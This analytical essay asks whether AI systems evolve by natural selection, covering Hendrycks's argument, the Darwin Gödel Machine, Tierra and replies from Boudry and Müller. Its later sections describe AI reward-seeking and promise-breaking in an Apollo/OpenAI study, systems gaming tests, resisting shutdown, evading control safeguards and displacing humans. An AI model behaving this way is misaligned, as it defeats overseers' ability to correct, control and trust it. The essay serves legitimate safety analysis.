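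In another version of the model, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the right behaviour in each generation, about 11 per cent of the gap is left after ten generations, even if no individual started with that behaviour. Individuals that also try several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt even faster. This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough, because very slow learning adapts less than selection does in the long run. It also assumes that learning moves behaviour in the right direction, which real training does not guarantee.

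### Whether training is selection

Most neural networks are trained by gradient descent. For each weight, an algorithm calculates how the network's error would change if the weight were slightly higher, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times. If training were a form of natural selection, every trained model would be a product of evolution.

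*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes training as variation and selection inside one network, because it amplifies patterns of weights that reduce error and weakens others. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, similarly compares a large network's random initial weights to variation and gradient descent to selective pressure.

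The mathematics of natural selection and gradient descent look similar. If the number of copies rises in a straight line with a trait, the selection term in Price's equation equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait, divided by average fitness. Gradient descent moves a weight by the slope of the error times a step size that the developers set. Both processes follow a slope, and variance scales the change in selection as step size does in gradient descent.

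Ordinary training is more like an animal learning than a species evolving. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, with some leaving fewer copies than others, and it stops once all members are alike. Gradient descent can improve a single network, because calculus gives the direction of improvement without any need to try the alternatives. No weight or pattern of weights leaves copies, so training does not meet Lewontin's condition of differential reproduction.

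Some training methods use selection. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, many networks train side by side, and the program periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

### What would be evolving

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) holds that selection is routine in AI but that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern systems, since many models are monolithic. This is true of a company that serves one model to everyone, because one model is not a population, but it is not true of the many altered versions of published models or the prompts that people share and edit. Whether AI meets Lewontin's conditions therefore depends on what one counts as a member of the population.

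| Unit | What copies it | What varies | What a copy inherits | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Servers, as demand rises | Conversation, notes, tools | Weights and prompt, but seldom what the copy learned | Demand, cost, operators who stop it |
| Set of weights | People who download or fine-tune it | Training data, fine-tuning, compression | Most of the numbers, and so most of the behaviour | Test scores, price, licence, reputation |
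| Model family | A company that releases a new generation | Size, skills, price, tone | Data, methods and sometimes the older model's outputs | Customers, investors, regulators |
| Prompt or agent template | Anyone who pastes it, or an agent that sets up another | Wording, tools, order of steps | The text, exact or edited | Results and popularity |
| Design idea | Engineers who read about it or change jobs | Details of the implementation | The principle, rebuilt in new code | Experiments, prestige, available hardware |

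Running copies of a model are the most numerous candidates for natural selection, but the least promising. Servers start thousands of identical copies when demand rises and shut them down when it falls. Any differences between copies usually disappear when their conversations end. An agent that writes notes for its successor is an exception, because the notes pass on something it learned. Models have also copied themselves to other machines in tests, but Müller and colleagues describe this as "not yet a consequence of evolution".

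Design ideas are at the other extreme. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which the model's representation of each word draws on the other words around it. Rival companies soon built their own transformers from scratch, so the idea passed between lineages that shared no weights or code. AI systems are now also used to breed ideas deliberately. *EvoSci* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that propose research hypotheses, score them and develop the better ones. One line of hypotheses concerned why networks sometimes learn a rule suddenly, long after memorising their examples. Over many rounds, the subject stayed the same while the proposed mechanism changed. This is what heritable variation in an idea would look like, though the evidence is qualitative.

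These units can arguably reproduce even though people or servers do the copying, since viruses also rely on the machinery of the cells they infect to copy them. Selection may not even require reproduction. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of simple unit on a grid of small environments. The program destroyed every unit at regular intervals, but by then the units had altered their environments so that these produced more units of the same type. The type that did this more effectively could prevail.

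Papale and colleagues had the origin of life in mind, and their model contains no new mutations, so it covers only the sorting of existing types. But something similar could happen with AI. If a company deletes an old chatbot whose phrases are widespread on the web and trains a new model from scratch on that web text, the new model can reproduce some of those phrases.

### Minimal and paradigmatic populations

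If so many things qualify, the useful question is how Darwinian each of them is. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith distinguished populations that barely meet the conditions from paradigmatic ones, in which selection can build complex new adaptations such as eyes. Burian, who reviewed the book, describes the framework as a series of parameters for judging how closely a population matches the standard. The main ones are:

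- how faithfully offspring inherit traits
- how much variation there is
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether similar variants have similar fitness
- how far success depends on a member's own features rather than on luck or location
- how far one member's reproduction comes at another's expense
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, as it is for eggs and sperm

*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends the view that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the paradigmatic cases.

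Running copies of a model are highly faithful and vary very little, a combination Boudry and Friederich also find in most computer viruses. A running copy's success also depends on demand and hardly at all on how it differs from other copies. But running copies fit the idea of specialised reproduction. They do the work and then end, like the cells of a body, while the weights and the prompt persist, like a germ line.

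Model weights come closer to the paradigm case. A small change to them usually changes behaviour only a little, so the fitness landscape is fairly smooth, and a model's success depends a good deal on its own abilities, although having a famous maker also helps. Copying is almost too accurate for evolution, which needs variation. Boudry and Friederich note that after proofreading and repair, cells make at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation, and they ask where mutations in AI would come from. Copying errors are an unlikely source, because software can check a downloaded file and fetch it again if a single digit is wrong. Nearly all variation comes from people or programs that change the weights on purpose. Models compete only partially, since downloading one takes nothing from another, although two models can't use the same chip at the same moment.

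Model families resemble empires, another of Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases. They compete, and some grow as others shrink, but there are few of them, luck matters a great deal, and it is often unclear what would count as the birth of a new one. Prompts and templates are numerous, take little effort to make and are easy to vary, all of which favors natural selection. However, changing one word can ruin a prompt, and people often combine parts of several prompts to make a new one. Design ideas are furthest from the paradigm case in how faithfully they are copied, because engineers rebuild them each time and often improve them.

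This mixing is one reason Boudry and Friederich doubt that the Darwinian model will explain much about AI. They argue that when developers borrow freely from rivals, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection has less effect. Open Forum compares this mixing to horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from others that are not their parents. The comparison counts against their argument, because bacteria swap genes constantly and antibiotic resistance spreads faster as a result. Mixing weakens selection among whole lineages, but a useful gene can then spread through many of them. In AI, mixing would shift selection from models towards prompts and ideas.

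Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one author of *Evolvable AI* works, treats the same feature as a reason for alarm, because AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. These views are compatible, since design makes the process both less Darwinian and faster, just as it raises the transmission term in Price's equation. However, design also makes it riskier to predict the traits of future AI from what blind selection has done to animals.

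### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best data on model lineages come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models and linked each one to the model it came from, if the developer had recorded it. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

Reproduction was very unequal. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, thirteen were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned. Only two, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

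To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, its languages and the task it performs. Members of the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite result, because a child differs from its parent by one set of changes, while two siblings differ by two. The observed pattern means that developers tend to change a given parent in the same direction.

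Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, about 15 per cent had different licences. About 84 per cent of those changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive ones. If the changes were random, no ordering would fit much more than half of them. Sometimes the child's licence seems to break the terms of its parent's. Models also drifted from many languages towards English alone, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

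Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits push models in these directions. In Price's terms, though, a consistent difference between parent and child counts as transmission, not selection. Testing for selection would require checking whether English-only models have more descendants than multilingual ones, or permissively licensed models more than restricted ones. The data show variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, but these changes from parent to child are not themselves evidence of selection.

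The labels are also a poor substitute for DNA. They describe a model but leave out its weights, which determine nearly everything it can do. Some of the resemblance between sibling models may come from software that fills in the same label for everyone who uses it. Models are also missing from the family tree if their developers didn't record a parent.

### Parasites in Tierra

Inheritance is common among models on Hugging Face, but there is little proof of selection. Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had both inheritance and selection, and no one chose which programs to copy. Ray put one program, 80 instructions long, into a virtual computer and let it copy itself. Random errors altered the copies. When memory filled up, the system removed programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray had designed the programming language so that small random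 changes often left a working program, which avoided the fragility that had limited VENUS and similar simulations.

*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes programs that competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared, then hosts that resisted them, then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. The early parasites were only 45 instructions long because they had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so parasites spread as long as there were enough hosts. Hyperparasites captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

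Nobody wrote these strategies or rewarded them. Ray decided how memory, errors and death worked, but he didn't score the programs. Their success depended on how well they copied themselves alongside other programs. This makes Tierra far closer to Godfrey-Smith's paradigm than anything on Hugging Face. It also shows that selection among programs can produce new behaviour without any intelligence guiding the process.

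Tierra's result doesn't transfer easily to today's AI. Its programs had no task except to persist, and the system gave them memory and processor time without requiring anything in return. A large model needs expensive chips that somebody usually has to pay for. Much of Tierra's evolution also consisted of programs becoming shorter, and it never produced anything like the steady growth in complexity that Ray had hoped for.

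### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Tierra, mutation was random and no one wrote a rule for selection. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system with intelligent mutation and a selection rule that they wrote. They named it partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

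The experiment began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round the system picked a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. The parent studied records of its attempts at the test tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the child and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Each run lasted 80 rounds. Only the software around the language model evolved.

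On SWE-bench, a test of real problems in open-source software, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. Such a gap is normal when one picks the best of many candidates on a short test, because luck tends to raise the winner's score.

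Most of the improvement was real, however. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although the run had not used that test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the original software solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved software solved 59.5 per cent. The useful changes were fairly ordinary, such as adding a tool that edits a few lines instead of a whole file, or trying a task several times and picking the best attempt.

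Two comparison runs help separate the effects of selection from those of redesign. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the system never got better at making improvements, and its gains levelled off early. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change held back everything after it. The full system did better than either. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their own parents and would have been lost if the system had kept only its highest-scoring agent.

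The agents meet all of Lewontin's conditions because they differ, children inherit their parents' code, and some agents have more children than others. But Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the formula for picking parents, which favours agents with high scores and few children. The agents could not edit that formula. In this respect the system is a breeder scenario, even though no person chose any individual parent.

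Later systems have changed how parents are chosen and what agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. This is a better basis for choosing parents than the agent's own score, since a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems, including Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

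These designs make it harder to judge from the model alone whether an AI system can evolve. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole agent system around a model against measurable thresholds. Testing only the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine would have shown no change after 80 rounds, because its weights stayed the same, even though changes to the surrounding software had more than doubled the number of problems the system could solve.

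## The argument that selection will favour AI systems that harm human interests

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding skill spread because Zhang and colleagues had written a rule that rewarded it. Outside the laboratory no single person writes the rule. Which AI systems spread depends on what customers buy, what armies order and what programmers copy. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argued in 2023 that these pressures will favour selfish systems. He condensed the argument into three steps in a set of lecture slides, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024). With the competition that drives it stated separately, it has four premises:

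1. Companies and states compete to build and use the most capable AI.
2. Competition weakens safety measures, which leaves natural selection as a dominant force in deciding which AI systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. Selfish systems that are more capable than people would displace humans from control.

Hendrycks illustrates this with an imagined company. Its AI has produced good advertisements from detailed descriptions for a year, so managers start asking simply for a new campaign based on past successes. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire, because companies that hold back fall behind. Some firms tell their agents not to break the law, but less scrupulous firms only tell theirs not to get caught. The latter agents have more options, so they tend to do better and other firms copy them, which spreads lawless AI even though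 hardly anyone set out to do so.

### Selfishness without motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" much as Dawkins did, for behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense because the relatives it protects carry many of the same genes. By the same reasoning, an AI system that helps its own copies and neglects people is selfish. So is a chatbot that begs its users not to turn it off, if some of them then keep it running. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also describes AI systems as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI, because this reduces human control over the AI's internal workings.

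This definition of selfishness also covers machines that nobody fears, such as power looms, which spread at the expense of hand weavers. Nor does it support Hendrycks's conclusion that selfish AI systems would have no motive to cooperate with humans. A trait that promotes its own spread can still consist of real concern for someone else, as parental love does. Genes for that love spread because loved children are more likely to survive. The outcome for humans depends on whether helping them leads to more or fewer copies of an AI system.

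### What competition does to safety

Few people dispute that companies and states compete over AI. Hendrycks noted that corporate investment in it grew from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021, and it has grown much further since. It is less clear how far competition pushes people into taking risks. Hendrycks imagines a government that is sure it will lose a war unless it lets AI control its weapons, and that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI if it does. If autonomous weapons would otherwise guarantee victory, its leaders will take the risk unless losing control is more than ten times as bad as losing the war.

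This result depends on the numbers. If autonomous weapons cut the chance of defeat only from 50 to 40 per cent, the same 10 per cent risk of losing control is worth taking only if losing control is less bad than defeat. The pressure is greatest when leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that restraint means certain defeat.

Hendrycks cites the shift from transparent programs to neural networks as evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect. Neural networks have since replaced most systems of this kind because they perform better, although even their developers don't fully understand how they reach their answers. But Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess, and developers had no transparent essay-writing program to give up.

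Customers also want some kinds of safety, including alignment in the sense of doing what users ask. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights that was trained to follow instructions over those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights and no such training.

People can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks predicted that models would spread by telling users what they wanted to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and praised their bad ideas. The company had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. After complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. User preferences had favoured a trait that was bad for users, but the company could still remove it.

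Hendrycks sees little point in separating natural selection from deliberate choice by humans. If a firm has to pick the most competitive AI or go out of business, he regards the choice as natural selection carried out by a person. In this broad sense, natural selection clearly dominates AI development, as it does any competitive industry. But his best examples of selfishness come from animals that no one was breeding. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A farmer who bred lions for gentleness would not keep the killers. Once "natural selection" includes choices by customers, the lions are no longer evidence of what it will favour. Boudry makes this point central to his reply in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that everything depends on the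 selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

### Why nature's altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of helpful behaviour. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks reviews the main ways such behaviour evolves and argues that none would reliably protect people from AI.

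Reciprocity is one reason animals cooperate. A vampire bat that shares blood may be fed in return on a night when it finds none, and an animal with a reputation for helping may get help from others. AI systems could gain from cooperating with people in the same way, but only while people have something to offer. Hendrycks compares the relationship that might follow to the one between humans and ravens. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do so little for them in return.

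Animals also help their relatives. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours a helpful act if

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so selection favours an act that costs the helper one offspring and gives a sibling three, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. Between exact copies of an AI system, r is 1, and help pays whenever it does more good than it costs. Between an AI system and a human, r is about 0, so no benefit to the human could make up for any cost. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AI systems favour one another over people. This holds for copies and close relatives, but models from rival lineages may have little in common, and the rule gives them no reason to side with each other either.

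Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members do not, but Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of humans and AI systems would lose to an all-AI group once the humans contributed nothing. Selection between groups can also make outsiders worse off. Chimpanzees, for example, often help members of their own troop and attack members of other troops.

Hendrycks points out that people who hope more intelligent systems will be more moral are making three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems would act on them. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 34 per cent. Even an AI system acting to maximise happiness in the world might replace humans with machines that could be happier on less energy.

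This argument is persuasive for help that leaves the helper worse off. But Hamilton's rule allows any amount of help to strangers if c is negative, meaning that the helper gains. A coding agent gains by doing good work for a customer, because the customer then pays to run more copies. Helpfulness can spread among AI systems without any of the mechanisms that altruism requires, as long as people decide which systems get chips and electricity and can tell real help from a good imitation. Hendrycks's conclusion is much more plausible if either condition fails.

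Developers can also train systems to care about people even where this brings no advantage. Evolution gave humans feelings that helped them raise their own children, and the same feelings lead some people to adopt unrelated children or feed stray cats. Hendrycks answers that other developers will build less caring systems, which will spread faster. The outcome depends on how much faster. If caring systems leave 1 per cent fewer copies per round than uncaring ones, the ratio of caring to uncaring systems halves in 69 rounds. If customers or regulators also remove 2 per cent of the uncaring systems each round, the caring systems' share grows instead. Hendrycks doesn't estimate either number, and the economist Tyler Cowen has complained more generally that people who warn of AI catastrophe don't offer a formal model.

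### From selfish systems to displaced humans

Hendrycks expects AI to become far more capable than people, partly because computer hardware is much faster than the brain. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have about 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. He adds that gorillas are stronger than humans but now depend on humans for their survival, even though most people do not want to harm them. Progress since he wrote in 2023 has made superhuman ability at many kinds of intellectual work much more plausible.

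He says that AI systems will be fitter than humans. But fitness compares variants that compete for places in the same population, and software that takes a clerk's job doesn't take a place in the human population. The argument that lost jobs lead to lost control therefore needs another premise, either that people's influence depends on their work or that AI systems will take resources people need. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that because humans and AI share some resources, an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. That is a good argument about systems that copy themselves without limit, but at present people still decide how much land and power data centres get.

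### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks thinks people can prevent the outcome he predicts, and he proposes several safeguards because each has weaknesses. Developers could give a system better goals, for example by having it do what the delegates in a simulated "moral parliament" agree on. Each ethical theory would have delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. Developers could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other neural networks to inspect the system's internal workings.

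He doesn't trust tests of behaviour alone. Volkswagen installed software that made its diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. An AI system that recognised a test could similarly behave better during the test than in ordinary use, and selection for good test results would then favour it.

Hendrycks's boldest proposal is a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state, in which many AI systems and humans band together to restrain any system that tries to dominate. He concedes that this fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined. The AI systems would also have to cooperate well with one another, which would make them better at colluding against people. Regulation and international agreements look more conventional and have a better record. Hendrycks notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over 20 years under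 a regulator that must approve new aircraft, even though airlines and manufacturers compete hard. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder to remove dangerous ones.

### Breeding, escape and *Evolvable AI*

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry focus on the control of reproduction, which Hendrycks treats as secondary. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels works on AI and robotics. They expect the worst behaviour in the ecosystem scenario, where nobody controls which systems reproduce. Selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, for example, parasites used their neighbours' copying instructions to reproduce.

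One model can be in both scenarios at once. For example, a company may decide which versions of an open-weight model to run on its own servers while other people freely copy and alter the published weights.

Breeding can go wrong too. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by how they behave, much as a farmer judges a cow by its milk, and that this makes rare disasters hard to rule out. A simple calculation supports the point about rare disasters. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophic failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a system used ten million times a day would fail catastrophically about 3,000 times a day.

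Another part of the argument is that usefulness conflicts with control. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal better at escaping. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and get around restrictions. The conflict is only partial, since a more intelligent system may also better understand what its users want. Which effect is larger depends on what the system is trying to do.

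The HUN-REN Centre warns that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a safeguard deletes 99 of every 100 unauthorised copies, a variant that survives half the time will have 50 times the survival rate of the others. If the safeguard deleted only half of all copies, even a variant that always survived would have only a twofold advantage.

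Stricter control gives a greater advantage to whatever evades it, but it also leaves fewer copies in which a variant able to evade it could arise. Doctors use this when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once, because a bacterium is very unlikely to become resistant to all of them. The warning is therefore a better argument for using several independent safeguards than for giving up on imperfect ones.

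### Fast evolution and simple dangers

Müller and colleagues think AI could evolve much faster than organisms, partly because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. It can also use parts that others have built. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from their neighbours, but they can't search for the ones they need. In an article for Stuff, the biologist Rob Brooks explains that a language model could predict what functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that supplies them.

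These advantages apply equally to systems that people breed on purpose, so speed alone does not lead to selfishness. But it leaves less time to notice a harmful trait and respond to it. A regulator who needs a year to write a rule can keep up with a model updated once a year, but not with prompts that agents revise every hour.

AI systems also do not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain and only five genes. It gets into an animal's nervous system and can make the animal aggressive, and the animal's bite then carries the virus to its next host. This ability evolved without any understanding, because variants that manipulated mammals in this way left more copies.

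Rabies also shows that people can control a simple threat. Vaccination has eliminated the disease in dogs across much of the world, and governments in Western Europe largely cleared it from foxes by dropping bait that contained vaccine. The virus could not anticipate any of this. Bacteria cannot anticipate new antibiotics either, yet they keep evolving resistance to them. Intelligence is clearly not necessary for harm, but a population of simple programs would be most dangerous if it could vary quickly and people were slow to respond.

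### Where the biologists claim less

Hendrycks argues that natural selection already applies to AI and that only its strength is in doubt. Müller and colleagues write that evolvable AI "may soon emerge" and that it "could mark" a new stage in evolution. They accept that it may still be at an early stage. According to Brooks, they also recognise that a catastrophe would be less likely if humans controlled selection as breeders do. Hendrycks has much less confidence in human selection because he expects competition to determine what humans select.

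They are no more cautious than he is about the stakes. Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle supports cheap precautions even if the danger is unlikely. It gives little guidance on expensive ones, because judging whether they are cost-effective requires some estimate of how likely the danger is.

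They add that their intuition matches Hendrycks's. Agreement between biologists and an AI researcher carries some weight, but the biologists had read and cited his paper, so these are not two independent findings.

### Selection inside training

The experimental evidence is better for selection during training, before anyone copies a finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to learn the task, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards only good work, nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which it had learned.

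To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, because a model might disbelieve a prompt that stated the grader's preferences or recognise it as a test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the task.

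The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

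Across 14 coding evaluations, late versions also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely on trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, the effect changed comparatively little during training, which makes it unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general. In one case, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model followed the grader instead of the user.

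Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The results are direct evidence that training can strengthen a trait its developers did not want. They do not show that the o3 model OpenAI released would break such promises, since the tested versions of o3 had no safety training. The trend was also stronger on some evaluations than on others.

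The mathematics resembles natural selection. In simple models of reinforcement learning, the probability p of a behaviour changes at a rate proportional to

p × (r − r̄)

where r is the reward for that behaviour and r̄ is the average reward. Biologists use the same formula, with fitness in place of reward, for the share of a variant in a population. Because of the factor p, a behaviour that the model hardly ever tries hardly ever gets stronger. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores a related "rich-get-richer" effect, and how it depends on the habits a model has when the training begins.

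Reward-seeking, the strategy of pleasing the grader, may be rare at first, but it can help with almost any graded task. Suppose a strategy doubles in strength for every 100 tasks on which it helps, and a model trains on 1,000 tasks of a single kind. Reward-seeking and a habit suited to that kind of task both double ten times, so a habit that began 100 times as strong as reward-seeking remains 100 times as strong. If the 1,000 tasks are instead split evenly among ten kinds, each with its own habit that also starts 100 times as strong, each habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking still doubles ten times and ends up about five times as strong as any of the habits.

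*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. If reward-seeking starts out less likely, a large enough increase in training diversity still lets it dominate, and the increase needed is related to the starting likelihood by roughly a power law. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Developers want varied training because it makes models more broadly capable, so they can't avoid the problem simply by narrowing the training.

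Still, behaviours inside a network do not reproduce during training, and developers can stop the run, change the scoring and start again from an earlier version. Selection between deployed systems depends on how many copies people or programs make, and nobody can recall a published model from everyone who has downloaded it. The two processes can also favour opposite traits. A model that cheats on its coding tests may do well in training but lose customers when its code fails. If customers choose by published test scores, however, the same cheating could help it spread. Training creates many of the differences between models, and what happens after release determines which become common.

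### How this differs from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is a much older argument for expecting dangerous AI, and it does not involve selection. The claim is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to survive and gain resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the case in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularised it. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it places no value on its own existence.

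Each of the three arguments could explain why an AI system avoids shutdown, but they depend on different facts.

| Explanation | Why a system might avoid shutdown | What it requires | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Systems that are hard to switch off stay in use and leave more copies | A population with heritable differences, over many rounds of copying | Systems that are easy to stop spread just as fast |
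| Reward-seeking | The system expects a grader to reward it for finishing the task | Training that rewards results, and beliefs about the grader | Changing those beliefs makes no difference |
| Instrumental convergence | The system foresees that it cannot reach its goal once it is off | A goal and enough foresight, even in a single system | Capable systems with long-term goals readily accept shutdown |

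Natural selection can also favour traits that reduce an individual's power or chance of survival. Hendrycks notes that elephants have evolved to be much smaller and weaker in places without predators, and that an animal may die to save its relatives. A lineage of AI systems could likewise spread because each version shuts down promptly and makes room for a better one. Instrumental convergence, by contrast, predicts that a system would resist a successor with different goals, even if that successor would spread well. Hendrycks also doubts that Bostrom's hypothetical AI that tries to turn the world into paperclips would last long among rivals without such a narrow goal.

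*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, warns against expecting AI systems to behave like organisms. Evolution shaped human goals to serve reproduction, whereas engineers give AI systems their goals. This is a good reason not to assume that today's models have an animal's drive to survive. The reason would be weaker in the ecosystem scenario, because selection would also act on the systems' goals.

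Giving a system exactly the right goal, including a willingness to be corrected, would prevent instrumental convergence from making that system dangerous, but it would not stop selection from favouring other systems. The safe system could behave perfectly and still become rare, because systems without its ethical constraints would leave more copies.

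## The reply that humans breed AI as they breed domestic animals

Whether AI systems without ethical constraints would leave more copies depends on who decides what gets copied. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replying to Hendrycks, compare AI to domestic animals. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies inherit some of it, and people have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Dogs therefore meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient.

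### What a breeder changes

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks counts selection by breeders as evolution when he argues that AI is evolving, but bases his prediction of selfishness on blind selection, where nobody foresees or intends the result. They agree that blind selection usually favours animals that fight for food and for their lives. But a dog that bites its owner is likely to leave fewer puppies than one that doesn't. Selection by agents with foresight is also less Darwinian on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions.

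Boudry and Friederich treat control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. A population is domesticated if people decide which of its members breed, and it goes feral if the animals escape and regain that choice. They consider today's AI domesticated by this standard. GPT-4 did not release altered copies of itself to compete until one of them became GPT-5. Even when developers use evolutionary algorithms, people decide when to start them, when to stop them and what to do with the results. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted that systems even slightly better at serving people would multiply generation after generation.

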